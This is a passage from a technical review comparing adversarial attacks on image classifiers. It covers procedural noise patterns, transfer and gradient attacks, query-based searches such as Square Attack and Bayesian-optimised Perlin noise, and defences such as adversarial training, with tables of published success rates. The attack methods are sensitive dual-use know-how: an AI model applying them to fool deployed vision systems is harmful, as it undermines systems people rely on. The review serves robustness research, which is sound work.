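Co and colleagues base their proposed explanation on what convolutional networks learn. Networks trained on natural photographs develop early-layer filters that resemble Gabor kernels and blobs of colour. These filters respond to low-level features, such as edges and stripes, which belong to no particular class. Later layers build on the filters' outputs for every picture, so a texture made of these features could disturb the network on almost any picture.

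The earlier arithmetic of random directions suggests why noise that matches a filter would be more effective. A filter in VGG-19's first layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. A patch of noise whose signs match those weights shifts the filter's output up to √27 (about 5.2) times as far as a typical random-sign patch of the same size. Because the network applies the same filter across the whole image, a regular texture can repeat the match at thousands of positions. In random-sign noise, the few patches that match by chance lie among others that shift the output the opposite way.

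Several findings fit this account. Khrulkov and Oseledets, whose work Co and colleagues cite, computed universal perturbations that change the output of a chosen layer as much as possible. The ones aimed at early layers fooled networks most often, and they look like procedural noise. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) analyses a linearised convolutional network and predicts sensitivity to Fourier basis functions, regular waves across the whole picture. Its experiments confirm the prediction.

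The wrong labels also suggest that the patterns act on features many classes share. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, no single wrong label accounted for more than 10% of the images. If a pattern worked by imitating an object's texture, most of the errors should fall on that object's class. Errors did occasionally concentrate on one class. With the strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3, 37.8% of the errors were "window screen", but with another pattern nearly as strong, the most common error was "quilt", at only 6.0%.

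An alternative explanation is that ImageNet networks rely more on texture than on shape, so an added texture misleads them. Co and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but argue that it doesn't explain why such faint textures have such a large effect. They also cite their result on YOLO v3, a network that locates objects as well as naming them, where three quarters of their Perlin patterns at least halved mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. That seems weak evidence against the texture explanation, since a detector could rely on texture too.

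The central claim remains a conjecture. Co and colleagues inferred it from visual resemblance and from the patterns' success on many images, without measuring what the patterns do to the early layers. The follow-up presents it as a hypothesis and suggests studying the hidden layers next. The idea that Perlin noise beats Gabor noise because it mixes low-level features in more complex ways is also untested.

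The weakness common to all five classifiers could come from their convolutional layers, their shared training data or their similar learning methods. Testing a model without convolutions might have separated these causes, but the experiment didn't include one.

### Simplex and Worley noise on eight networks

In *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021), Yan, Deng and colleagues tested Simplex and Worley noise with ε = 0.0465 on a 0–1 scale, or about 12 levels out of 255. They generated Simplex noise in two, three and four dimensions, and Worley noise from 50 or 100 points. The attacks were untargeted and used no queries. The table gives evasion rates. It omits three-dimensional Simplex noise because its rates were within one percentage point of the two-dimensional ones.

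| Dataset and network | Simplex, 2D | Simplex, 4D | Worley, 50 points | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 49.4% | 50.7% | 59.3% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 58.5% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 54.1% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| ImageNet, NAS | 35.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 41.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 34.6% | 37.4% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 34.6% | 37.4% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
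| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 35.6% | 39.0% | 34.0% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SENet | 19.9% | 21.9% | 17.2% | 20.2% |

NAS is a convolutional network designed by automated search, and SENet reweights the channels of each feature map. Each was the most robust network on its dataset. Worley noise was more effective on ImageNet, while four-dimensional Simplex noise was more effective on CIFAR-10.

These rates include clean errors. If the ImageNet networks had the same clean errors as in the tests by Co and colleagues, Worley noise with 100 points had a success rate of about 53% on Inception v3, 48% on ResNet-50 and 46% on VGG-19. The Inception v3 rate is higher than the 46% for the median Perlin pattern, and Worley noise reached it with a smaller budget.

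Some of these figures may be unreliable. The Simplex rates for Network in Network and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 are identical to the last digit in all three versions, which suggests a copying error. On ImageNet, the Simplex rates of about 50% on Inception v3 conflict with a later experiment in the same paper, where the model was still about 73% accurate under the same noise. The Worley results in the two experiments agree much more closely.

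Yan and colleagues conclude that their two kinds of noise outperform Perlin and Gabor noise, as well as PGD, BIM and MI-FGSM perturbations transferred from another model. They compared the kinds of noise using one setting of the main parameters for each, such as a sine frequency of 36 for Perlin noise. When Co and colleagues varied the parameters of Perlin noise, its evasion rate on a single model ranged from 26% to 73%, so a comparison at one setting is weak evidence of which kind of noise is strongest.

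### What training on gradient attacks protects against

Ensemble adversarial training gave Inception-ResNet v2 only partial protection against patterned noise. It lowered the success rate from 84% to 74% for the best of 1,000 Perlin patterns, and from 48% to 32% for the strong single pattern. The error on clean images stayed at 20.1%. Co and colleagues think the gradient perturbations used in training were mostly fine-grained, which would explain why the model learned to resist fine patterns better than coarse ones.

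Training directly with PGD seems to do much better, at least on small images. Yan and colleagues tested defended and undefended networks at the same budget of about 12 levels, and the table gives each network's accuracy over all test images. The CIFAR-10 columns compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a PGD-trained network, and the ImageNet columns compare an ordinary Inception v3 with an ensemble adversarially trained one.

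| Noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, PGD | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 91.8% | 87.2% | 78.0% | 74.1% |
| Gabor | 76.2% | 85.2% | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| Perlin | 63.3% | 85.5% | 53.4% | 64.7% |
| Simplex, 4D | 48.0% | 86.2% | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| Worley, 100 points | 51.6% | 86.0% | 32.3% | 55.9% |

The PGD-trained network performed almost the same on every type of noise, although it was not trained on any of these textures. The TRADES-trained network was similarly stable. Ensemble training improved performance against Worley noise considerably, but the network still scored 18 points lower on it than on Gaussian noise.

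The choice of training attack may not be the only reason for this stability. PGD training uses the network's own gradients instead of those of other models, but CIFAR-10 also has smaller images and only ten classes. On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues also tested a network that combines PGD training with layers that denoise its feature maps. Its accuracy stayed between 63.0% and 64.2% under every kind of noise, which is well above the ensemble-trained network's accuracy under Worley noise but well below that network's accuracy under Gaussian noise. The stability therefore isn't confined to small images, although the denoising layers may account for part of it. All these results come from a few fixed pattern settings, and an attacker who could try 1,000 patterns on each image would surely do better.

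Simple filtering helps less reliably. Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours. This lowered the median and mean evasion rates by 13 to 17 points for Perlin noise and 7 to 11 for Gabor noise. Yan and colleagues found that filters had practically no effect on ImageNet, but that an edge-preserving filter kept VGG-19's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 86% under Simplex and Worley noise.

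### Perlin noise in recent attacks

Recent work often uses procedural noise as a component of another attack. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (Zhuang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses Perlin noise to add fog to aerial and satellite pictures. The method sums six octaves of noise, each half as strong as the one before, and leaves out the sine function, so the fog has soft edges. Each pixel's final value is a weighted average of the fog layer (60%) and the original picture (40%).

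The FogFool method sets no perturbation budget, and its changes are large. On a 0–1 scale, a pixel with a value of 0.3 rises by 0.18, or about 46 levels out of 255, where the fog mask is 0.5. Yet random fog at this density did little harm, and most of the eight convolutional networks kept over 90% of their clean accuracy.

The banded patterns, with changes of 16 levels, did far more damage than the fog did, which suggests that fine bands and sharp edges matter more than the size of the change. This conclusion is only tentative, because the fog experiment used different pictures, had at most 44 classes and blended the noise into the picture instead of adding it.

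In the white-box setting, FogFool gets nearly all of its strength from following the gradient, much as PGD does after a random start. It takes 20 steps with momentum, as MI-FGSM does, but changes the fog mask instead of the picture and smooths the mask after each step. Apart from the smoothing, these steps can move a pixel by at most 9.6 levels, far less than the fog itself does. The average untargeted success rate was 96.8% on the UC Merced dataset and almost 100% on the larger NWPU dataset, compared with 99.8% and almost 100% for ordinary PGD.

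Zhuang and colleagues also describe a 2025 query attack by Ma and colleagues that draws clouds with Perlin noise and searches for parameters that fool the target. Outside classification, *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used banded Perlin noise against the detector YOLOv5, with a limit of 30, nearly twice the usual 16. On 999 pictures of vehicles, the detector's mean average precision fell from 0.289 to 0.164, and a small denoising network raised it only to 0.170. The study didn't test random signs at the same limit, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the pattern and how much from the size of the perturbation.

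## Attacks without access to the target's gradients

Iterative gradient attacks fool undefended convolutional networks almost every time when the attacker has the network's weights. Without the weights, the attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model, use the target's outputs to improve a perturbation, or submit a noise pattern without refining it. Patterned noise works equally well when the weights are hidden, because generating it doesn't require them, so it compares much better with gradient attacks in this setting.

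### Why a perturbation weakens on another model

For linear classifiers, how well a surrogate's gradient works against the target depends on how closely their weights agree. Suppose the target has weights w and the surrogate w′. FGSM on the surrogate moves each pixel value by ε according to the sign of w′ᵢ, which shifts the target's score by ε Σᵢ wᵢ sign(w′ᵢ). Pixels where the two weights have the same sign push the target towards an error, and the others push it back. If both sets of weights are Gaussian, centred on zero and correlated at ρ, the average shift is ρ times the shift from FGSM on the target itself.

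With a correlation of 0.1, the attacker loses nine tenths of the effect. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the remaining tenth is still about 31 times the shift from a typical random-sign pattern. Even a poor surrogate should therefore easily beat unstructured noise, but it may not beat patterned noise, which already favours directions that convolutional networks are sensitive to.

Iterative attacks also overfit to the surrogate, as Dong and colleagues argued, because each later step follows the curvature of the surrogate's loss, which may differ from the target's. Lin and colleagues compare crafting a perturbation to training a model. The perturbation corresponds to the model's weights, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data. Extra steps improve the fit to the surrogate but may worsen the fit to the target. The analogy suggests using a better optimisation method, such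 as momentum, and more "training data", meaning several surrogates.

Other explanations concern what models have in common. Djilani and colleagues list ten theories, including that models trained for the same task learn similar decision boundaries and that they rely on the same features, which correlate with the labels but are invisible to people. Most of the supporting experiments used simple attacks, large budgets and undefended targets, so the theories may not hold for robust models.

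### Transfer rates between convolutional networks

Lin and colleagues also tested their Inception v3 perturbations on other ImageNet networks. These attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16, and used no queries. The table compares their success rates with the white-box rates on Inception v3.

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
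| FGSM | 67.1% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| I-FGSM | 99.9% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 15.3% |
| PGD | 99.5% | 17.3% | 15.1% | 13.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 100.0% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 41.0% |

PGD's success rate drops from 99.5% on the source model to 17.3% on Inception v4. FGSM is by far the weakest attack on the source model but transfers better than I-FGSM and PGD, as expected if the iterative attacks overfit to that model.

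NI-FGSM is a variant of MI-FGSM that computes each gradient at the point where the accumulated gradient is about to move the image. In a separate test with 4 to 16 steps, NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of steps. Dong and colleagues found that momentum more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer rate in most pairs of models. MI-FGSM's rate on Inception v4 should therefore lie between 20.7% and 52.6%.

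The BlackboxBench leaderboard lists transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for targeted and untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ranges below cover these four settings, again with Inception v3 as the surrogate. The last row shows one of the strongest attacks on the leaderboard.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 22.4–68.7% | 7.5–43.2% | 4.0–32.5% |
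| MI-FGSM | 28.5–74.5% | 11.2–51.0% | 4.1–32.9% |
| PGD | 43.5–80.0% | 15.5–54.4% | 4.1–32.6% |
| Bayesian attack | 96.0–99.9% | 70.0–97.0% | 4.6–33.7% |

Here PGD transfers better than MI-FGSM, which transfers better than I-FGSM, and this order holds on average for all four surrogates in all four settings. On ImageNet, however, PGD came last. The two sets of tests differ in image size, step size and probably much else, and Cinà and colleagues found that PGD's strength varies widely between software libraries, so knowing which attacks were used isn't enough to predict which one transfers best.

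The adversarially trained network's error rate barely depends on the attack, even though the Bayesian attack does far better than I-FGSM on the other targets. Much of the 33% at the upper end may therefore be errors that the attack didn't cause.

How well perturbations transfer between two models also depends on the direction. PGD perturbations computed on VGG-19 had success rates of 40.0–67.8% on Inception v3, compared with 15.5–54.4% in the other direction. An experiment that uses Inception v3 to attack VGG-19 may therefore understate how effective transfer attacks can be.

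### Patterned noise against PGD, BIM and MI-FGSM

Yan and colleagues used that pair of networks to compare transferred perturbations directly with Simplex and Worley noise. They computed the perturbations on Inception v3 and used them to attack VGG-19. All the attacks were untargeted, used no queries and had a perturbation limit of ε = 0.0465 on a 0–1 scale, or about 12 levels out of 255. The success rates below are approximate conversions that use a clean error of 29.4%, which Co and colleagues measured for VGG-19 on their own 5,000 images.

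| Attack on VGG-19 | Evasion rate | Approximate success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.2% | 0% |
| BIM (I-FGSM) | 39.4% | 14% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.0% | 15% |
| Simplex noise, 4D | 61.2% | 45% |
| Worley noise, 100 points | 62.1% | 46% |

Converting evasion rates to success rates makes the gap look even larger. Noise has about one and a half times the evasion rate of MI-FGSM but three times its success rate, and PGD seems to have added almost no errors.

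The transfer and noise attacks probably ran on different sets of images. The transfer attacks used 10,000 ImageNet validation images, while the noise rates match, to four digits, those from an earlier experiment in the paper that apparently covered all 50,000. The difference in images can't explain much of the gap, because the sampling error for 10,000 randomly chosen images is only about half a percentage point.

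The weakness of the gradient attacks is a more serious concern. Yan and colleagues report a success rate of around 90% on Inception v3 itself, whereas iterative attacks in other studies reached nearly 100% with a slightly larger budget. A transfer success rate of zero for PGD is also hard to reconcile with the 13–17% that Lin and colleagues measured. Image size may have contributed. Inception v3 takes larger images than VGG-19, so a perturbation computed on one has to be rescaled for the other, which would blur a fine gradient perturbation more than a coarse texture.

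The experiment therefore shows that patterned noise beats basic gradient attacks computed on a single surrogate that is rather different from the target. Yan and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-56 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target, and noise again did better.

### Stronger transfer attacks

Newer transfer attacks try to stop the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. Lin and colleagues tested several methods that can be added to an iterative attack:

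- DIM randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient.
- TIM smooths each gradient by averaging it over neighbouring pixels, here with a 7 by 7 kernel.
- SI divides all the pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, computes a gradient for each of these five copies and averages the results. The surrogate's loss changes little when a picture is darkened, so the copies serve as extra surrogates at no training cost.

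Their results can be compared with those for Perlin noise because both studies attacked Inception-ResNet v2 and its ensemble adversarially trained version at ε = 16. Co and colleagues followed a single Perlin pattern across five models. An attacker who tried all 1,000 patterns on Inception v3 and kept the best would have chosen the same one, so using it on the other networks amounts to a transfer attack with noise, with the same surrogate as the gradient attacks in the table. The Perlin success rates are converted from evasion rates.

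| Prepared on Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Same network, ensemble adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| FGSM | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Best Perlin pattern | 48% | 32% |
| NI-FGSM | 51.4% | 6.4% |
| DIM | 62.9% | 9.7% |
| TIM and DIM | 63.0% | 22.5% |
| NI-FGSM with SI, TIM and DIM | 80.9% | 40.7% |

On the undefended network, Perlin noise clearly beats PGD and FGSM, roughly matches NI-FGSM and loses to the stronger attacks. On the adversarially trained version, only the full combination beats the noise. The comparison slightly favours the noise, because the gradient attacks were tested on images that almost every model labelled correctly, which probably lie farther from a decision boundary.

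Smoothing the gradient barely changes the success rate on the undefended network (62.9% and 63.0%) but more than doubles it on the adversarially trained one. The same happened with two other surrogates, Inception v4 and ResNet-101. This fits Co and colleagues' suggestion that ensemble adversarial training makes a network resistant mainly to fine patterns. A smoothed gradient produces a coarser perturbation, so the gradient attack works better on this network because it becomes more like patterned noise.

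Adding surrogates helps even more. With four undefended networks as surrogates, the success rate on the adversarially trained version rose from 22.5% to 73.3% for TIM and DIM, and from 40.7% to 90.3% for the full combination. One of the four was the undefended Inception-ResNet v2, which has the same architecture as the target, and an attacker might not have such a close match. With four surrogates, five copies and 16 steps, the attack also requires 320 gradients per image, whereas a noise pattern requires none and works on many images.

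A good surrogate can also make up for a much smaller budget. Djilani and colleagues used a Wide ResNet as the surrogate to attack an undefended ResNet-50 with ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale, a quarter of the budget in the table. The strongest transfer attack, LGV, changed the predicted label on 90.1% of 5,000 ImageNet images. LGV continues the surrogate's training at a high learning rate, saves versions of the network along the way and computes gradients on them. Noise therefore loses its advantage on undefended convolutional networks once the attacker has a closely related surrogate and a modern method.

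On an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at the same budget, however, none of the ten transfer attacks reached 3% success. Replacing the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one raised success by about six percentage points on average across robust targets, but lowered it by 35 points on the undefended ResNet-50. *BlackboxBench* also found that perturbations transfer better between models trained in the same way, and attributes this to the models' sensitivity to similar spatial frequencies. Unlike an attacker using noise, a transfer attacker therefore has to guess how the target was trained.

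### Universal perturbations computed from gradients

The attacks so far compute a separate perturbation for each image, while a noise pattern is the same for all of them. A fairer comparison is between noise and a universal perturbation, which is computed from a model's gradients but also applied unchanged to every image. Yan and colleagues compared the two on VGG-19 with ε = 0.04, or about 10 levels out of 255. The table shows some of their results.

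| Perturbation | Model that supplied the gradients | Training images used | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | Inception v1 | yes | 39.9% |
| FFF | VGG-19 | no | 51.0% |
| GD-UAP | VGG-19 | no | 52.3% |
| GD-UAP | VGG-F | no | 54.3% |
| GD-UAP | ResNet-152 | no | 40.9% |
| GD-UAP | ResNet-152 | yes | 49.6% |
| Simplex noise, 4D | none | no | 55.2% |
| Worley noise, 100 points | none | no | 56.0% |

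UAP, the original method, applies DeepFool to one training image after another and accumulates the results. FFF and GD-UAP search for a perturbation that produces unusually large activations in the network's hidden layers, so they can work without images.

Noise has the highest evasion rates, but Worley noise leads the best GD-UAP perturbation by only 1.7 points, much less than the differences between individual noise patterns. More surprisingly, FFF and GD-UAP do no better than noise even when they use VGG-19's own gradients, though neither used training images in those rows. The comparison omits the attack most likely to have the highest evasion rate, a perturbation computed on VGG-19 with training images. Two of the GD-UAP figures also appear twice in the full table, for different source models, so at least one pair may be a copying error.

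The results support the view that procedural noise is about as good as a universal perturbation computed without data. But both may be weak at small budgets. Djilani and colleagues tested a universal perturbation computed on a Wide ResNet against an undefended ResNet-50, and at ε = 4 it changed the label on only 7.1% of images. LGV, using the same surrogate, changed 87.4%. Noise may do just as badly at that budget, since it can't adapt to the image either.

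### Tuning noise with queries

An attacker who can query the target can search for a pattern that works on a particular image. Perlin noise has only four parameters, so the search space is tiny compared with the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception v3 input. Co and colleagues searched it with Bayesian optimisation, which works as follows:

1. Query the target with a few parameter settings and record the probability it gives to the true label.
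2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts this probability for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Choose the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far.
4. Query the target with that setting, update the model, and repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

They compared this with L-BFGS, random choice of parameters, and a bandit attack. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates how the probability changes with each parameter. The bandit attack estimates the gradient with respect to the pixels from the target's outputs for slightly different inputs. It saves queries by reusing its estimate from earlier steps and assuming neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. All the attacks were untargeted and were run against Inception v3 at ε = 16.

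| Attack | Query limit | Average queries per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 100 | 7.0 | 91.6% |
| Perlin, Bayesian optimisation | 1,000 | 8.4 | 92.8% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 100 | 19.8 | 71.7% |
| Perlin, L-BFGS | 1,000 | 70.1 | 86.5% |
| Perlin, random parameters | 1,000 | 36.3 | 91.6% |
| Bandit | 100 | 29.0 | 36.7% |
| Bandit | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Bandit | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

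Perlin noise needs so few queries largely because a typical pattern already fools the network on nearly half the images. Bayesian optimisation reduces the average number of queries from 36.3 to 7.0, but choosing patterns at random eventually fools just as many images. With random choice, the attacker only has to see the predicted label, while Bayesian optimisation and the bandit attack use the network's output probabilities.

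The averages omit failed attacks, which use the whole query limit. With failures included, Bayesian optimisation uses about 15 queries per image with a limit of 100, and about 80 with a limit of 1,000. The higher limit adds 1.2 percentage points of success, or roughly one extra success for every 5,400 extra queries. Perlin noise seems unable to fool the classifier on the remaining images, whatever parameters the attacker chooses. The bandit attack can change every pixel independently, so it keeps improving and overtakes Perlin noise between 1,000 and 10,000 queries.

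The attacker can also use queries to find one good universal pattern. Co and colleagues optimised Perlin noise on as few as 50 images, and the resulting pattern had an evasion rate of 71.4% on 5,000 other images, or a success rate of about 63%. The search converged within 100 trials, each querying all 50 images, so it used at most 5,000 queries. The attacker could then apply the pattern to any number of images without further queries.

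Yan and colleagues claim that untuned Simplex and Worley noise also beats query attacks. On VGG-19, the noise had a higher evasion rate than two versions of a simple search limited to 1,000 queries per image, and than a combinatorial method called the parsimonious attack, limited to 500. On CIFAR-10, where the limits were between 100 and 500 queries, the claim held only when ε was at least 0.031. The outcome depends largely on these limits. In BlackboxBench's tests on a VGG-19, the parsimonious attack succeeded on every image, but it used a median of 146 queries in one setting and 543 in another.

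### Square Attack

Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and raise or lower the colour values in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the change inside it to +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour.
3. Query the target and compute the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. Keep the square if the margin shrinks, and otherwise restore the previous values.
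4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

A large square changes many neighbouring values together, so one query can test a much bigger change than changing a single pixel would. The method starts from patterned noise, as Co and colleagues' attack does, but it can combine thousands of squares and isn't limited to patterns that four parameters can describe.

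The BlackboxBench leaderboard compares it with the bandit attack. The ranges again cover four settings, and the last column is for an adversarially trained network.

| Attack | Median queries, ResNet-50 | Success rate, ResNet-50 | Success rate, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 26–992 | 91.8–100% | 7.0–53.4% |
| Bandit | 63–1,356 | 91.4–100% | 0–38.4% |

Square Attack had the lower median query count in every setting, although both attacks eventually fooled ResNet-50 about equally often. *BlackboxBench* names MCG, which combines queries with information from surrogates, as the best attack that uses scores. In one setting, MCG's median on ResNet-50 was a single query, so its starting perturbation fooled the network on at least half of the images. In the same setting, it succeeded on 95.6% of images for the adversarially trained network, compared with 53.4% for Square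 Attack. The advantage was much smaller in another setting, where the rates were 17.4% and 11.2%.

Attackers who see only the predicted label usually need more queries. CISA, the best such attack according to *BlackboxBench*, had median query counts of 124 to 2,544 on ResNet-50. Every type of query attack needs more queries for images far from a decision boundary, which matches how sensitivity to Perlin noise varies between images.

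Square Attack was the most successful black-box attack that Djilani and colleagues tested against adversarially trained networks. At ε = 4, it changed the label on 16.1% of images for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 8.6% for a large ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with a stronger defence. No transfer attack exceeded 1.1% on the ConvNeXt. They report a rate of 79.0% for Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50, but elsewhere they give 79% for a perturbation budget of 16 and twice as many queries, so it is unclear which budget produced that figure.

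Defenders can counter query attacks by adding a little random noise to each input. The target's scores then fluctuate, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a small change helped. In the leaderboard's tests of this defence, Square Attack's success rate fell to between 36% and 81%.

### Which attack leads under each kind of access

An attacker with neither a surrogate nor queries is mostly limited to patterned noise or a universal perturbation computed by someone else. At budgets of 10 to 16 levels, patterned noise does at least as well as the universal perturbations compared with it. A single pattern at these budgets can fool an undefended convolutional network on about half of the images.

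When the attacker has a surrogate model but can't query the target, the best gradient attacks work best on undefended networks, provided that the surrogate resembles the target. Plain PGD or I-FGSM from a dissimilar surrogate does worse than patterned noise. The choice is harder when the target has had some form of adversarial training that the attacker can't identify. Patterned noise did well against ensemble adversarial training, but against PGD-trained networks it is little better than unstructured noise, and transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates also fail against them.

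For an attacker with no surrogate model and at most about 100 queries per image, tuned Perlin noise is the best-supported choice at ε = 16, although Co and colleagues tested it against the bandit attack and not against Square Attack. With thousands of queries, methods that can change every pixel outperform it. An attacker with both queries and a suitable surrogate should combine them, because a perturbation transferred from the surrogate often succeeds on the first query and gives the search a better starting point when it fails.

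## Measured success against convolutional networks and transformers

No study found so far runs noise, FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM against both convolutional networks and transformers on the same images at the same budgets, though one may exist. The closest is *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026), which tests Gaussian noise and all three gradient attacks on the same DeiT models. However, its budgets differ between attacks, and it gives results only for transformers.

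The table therefore combines results from separate experiments by Akkaya and colleagues, Mahmood and colleagues, and Co and colleagues, and from a large benchmark of transfer attacks by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. All the attacks are untargeted, and budgets are in levels out of 255. The rates are attack success rates, except those with an asterisk, which are evasion rates. A dash means the study gives no result for that kind of model.

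| Attack | Access | Budget | Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs, median pattern | no-query | 16 | ImageNet | Inception v3: 6% | – | Co and colleagues |
| Perlin noise, median pattern | no-query | 16 | ImageNet | Inception v3: 46% | – | Co and colleagues |
| Gaussian noise | no-query | σ = 25.5 | ImageNet-100 | – | DeiT-S: 7.5% | Akkaya and colleagues |
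| FGSM | white-box | 16 | ImageNet | ResNet-50: 88.2% | ViT-B-16: 76.9% | Mahmood and colleagues |
| PGD | white-box | 16 | ImageNet | ResNet-50: 100% | ViT-B-16: 100% | Mahmood and colleagues |
| MI-FGSM | white-box | 16 | ImageNet | ResNet-50: 100% | ViT-B-16: 100% | Mahmood and colleagues |
| FGSM | white-box | 8 | ImageNet-100 | – | DeiT-S: 49.7% | Akkaya and colleagues |
| MI-FGSM | white-box | 8 | ImageNet-100 | – | DeiT-S: 98.9% | Akkaya and colleagues |
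| PGD | white-box | 25.5 | ImageNet-100 | – | DeiT-S: 99.0% | Akkaya and colleagues |
| MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 | transfer | 16 | ImageNet | VGG-16: 57.9%* | ViT: 14.5%* | Wang and colleagues |
| OPS from ResNet-50 | transfer | 16 | ImageNet | VGG-16: 98.8%* | ViT: 90.6%* | Wang and colleagues |
| TGR from ViT | transfer | 16 | ImageNet | ResNet-50: 57.9%* | Swin: 75.1%* | Wang and colleagues |

Readers can use the table to compare convolutional networks and transformers under gradient attacks but not under noise, because no noise row has figures for both.

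### White-box attacks

Mahmood and colleagues tested each attack on 1,000 images that the target model had labelled correctly. Their ImageNet models were three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) networks. BiT networks are convolutional, but like the ViTs they were first trained on a larger image collection. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, PGD and MI-FGSM fooled all seven models on every image.

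The CIFAR-10 results, at 8 levels, were nearly as one-sided. PGD and MI-FGSM both fooled the four convolutional networks on every image. Against the four transformers, PGD succeeded on at least 98.2% of images and MI-FGSM on at least 94.1%. Two other gradient attacks reduced every transformer's accuracy to zero on both datasets.

FGSM's success rate varied more between models than any other attack's. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks were both the easiest and the hardest to fool with FGSM, which succeeded on 71–77% of images for the ResNets and 15–34% for the BiT networks. The transformers fell between them at 44–62%. BPDA, an attack designed to get around gradient masking, showed smaller differences on CIFAR-10, with success rates of about 95% for the ResNets, 71–87% for the transformers and 83–85% for the BiT networks. Resisting FGSM is a poor sign of safety. The BiT network that withstood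 FGSM on 85% of images failed on all of them under PGD, so harmful perturbations existed that FGSM's single step had missed.

FGSM results also vary a lot between studies of the same architecture. At 16 levels, Mahmood and colleagues measured a success rate of 88.2% on ResNet-50, while Wang and colleagues measured an evasion rate of only 49.2%, even counting any images the network got wrong without an attack. The two groups used different images and may have used different trained weights. A gap of ten or twenty points between a transformer in one paper and a convolutional network in another is therefore weak evidence that either architecture is more robust.

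The 2026 results from Akkaya and colleagues cover newer training methods and a smaller budget. They trained DeiT models on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged three training runs. They also tested their own Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which adds to DeiT small convolutions that mix each patch with its neighbours before self-attention, and a step in every layer that selects which patches to process and leaves the others unchanged. A setting controls the target share of patches to process.

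The table gives success rates, converted from their accuracy figures. The iterative attacks with a budget of 8 took ten steps.

| Attack | Budget | DeiT-S | DeiT-B | FDT-S, all patches | FDT-S, 20% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | σ = 25.5 | 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| FGSM | 8 | 49.7% | 44.3% | 39.8% | 21.5% |
| FGSM with a random start | 8 | 72.9% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 57.6% |
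| I-FGSM | 8 | 92.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 45.0% |
| APGD | 8 | 89.0% | 89.2% | 91.6% | 38.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 8 | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 78.0% |
| PGD | 25.5 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 75.6% |

Before clipping, the Gaussian noise has about 3.2 times the ℓ2 length of the FGSM perturbation. It still fooled DeiT-S on only 7.5% of images, compared with 49.7% for FGSM. The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its length on transformers too, as expected from the √d law for random noise.

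MI-FGSM beat I-FGSM on both DeiT models with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Dong and colleagues could not have seen such a difference on convolutional networks with a budget of 16 levels, because both attacks succeeded almost every time. The PGD row doesn't show whether PGD is stronger than MI-FGSM, because PGD had more than three times the budget but only five steps.

APGD, the improved PGD from Croce and Hein, did worse than plain I-FGSM on DeiT-S. On the smallest model, DeiT-T, it succeeded on 74% of images, compared with 98% for I-FGSM. Ten steps may be too few for a method that adjusts its step size as it goes. An evaluation using only APGD would have overestimated DeiT-T's robustness.

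The FDT that aims to process 20% of the patches looks much harder to attack, but part of that may be gradient masking. FGSM with a random start fooled it more often than I-FGSM or APGD did, and Athalye and colleagues list a single-step attack beating iterative ones as a warning sign of masking. Masking is also plausible because the model's choice of patches is a yes-or-no decision with no usable derivative. All twelve attacks in the study rely on gradients, so it lacks a gradient-free attack, such as Square Attack, that could expose any masking.

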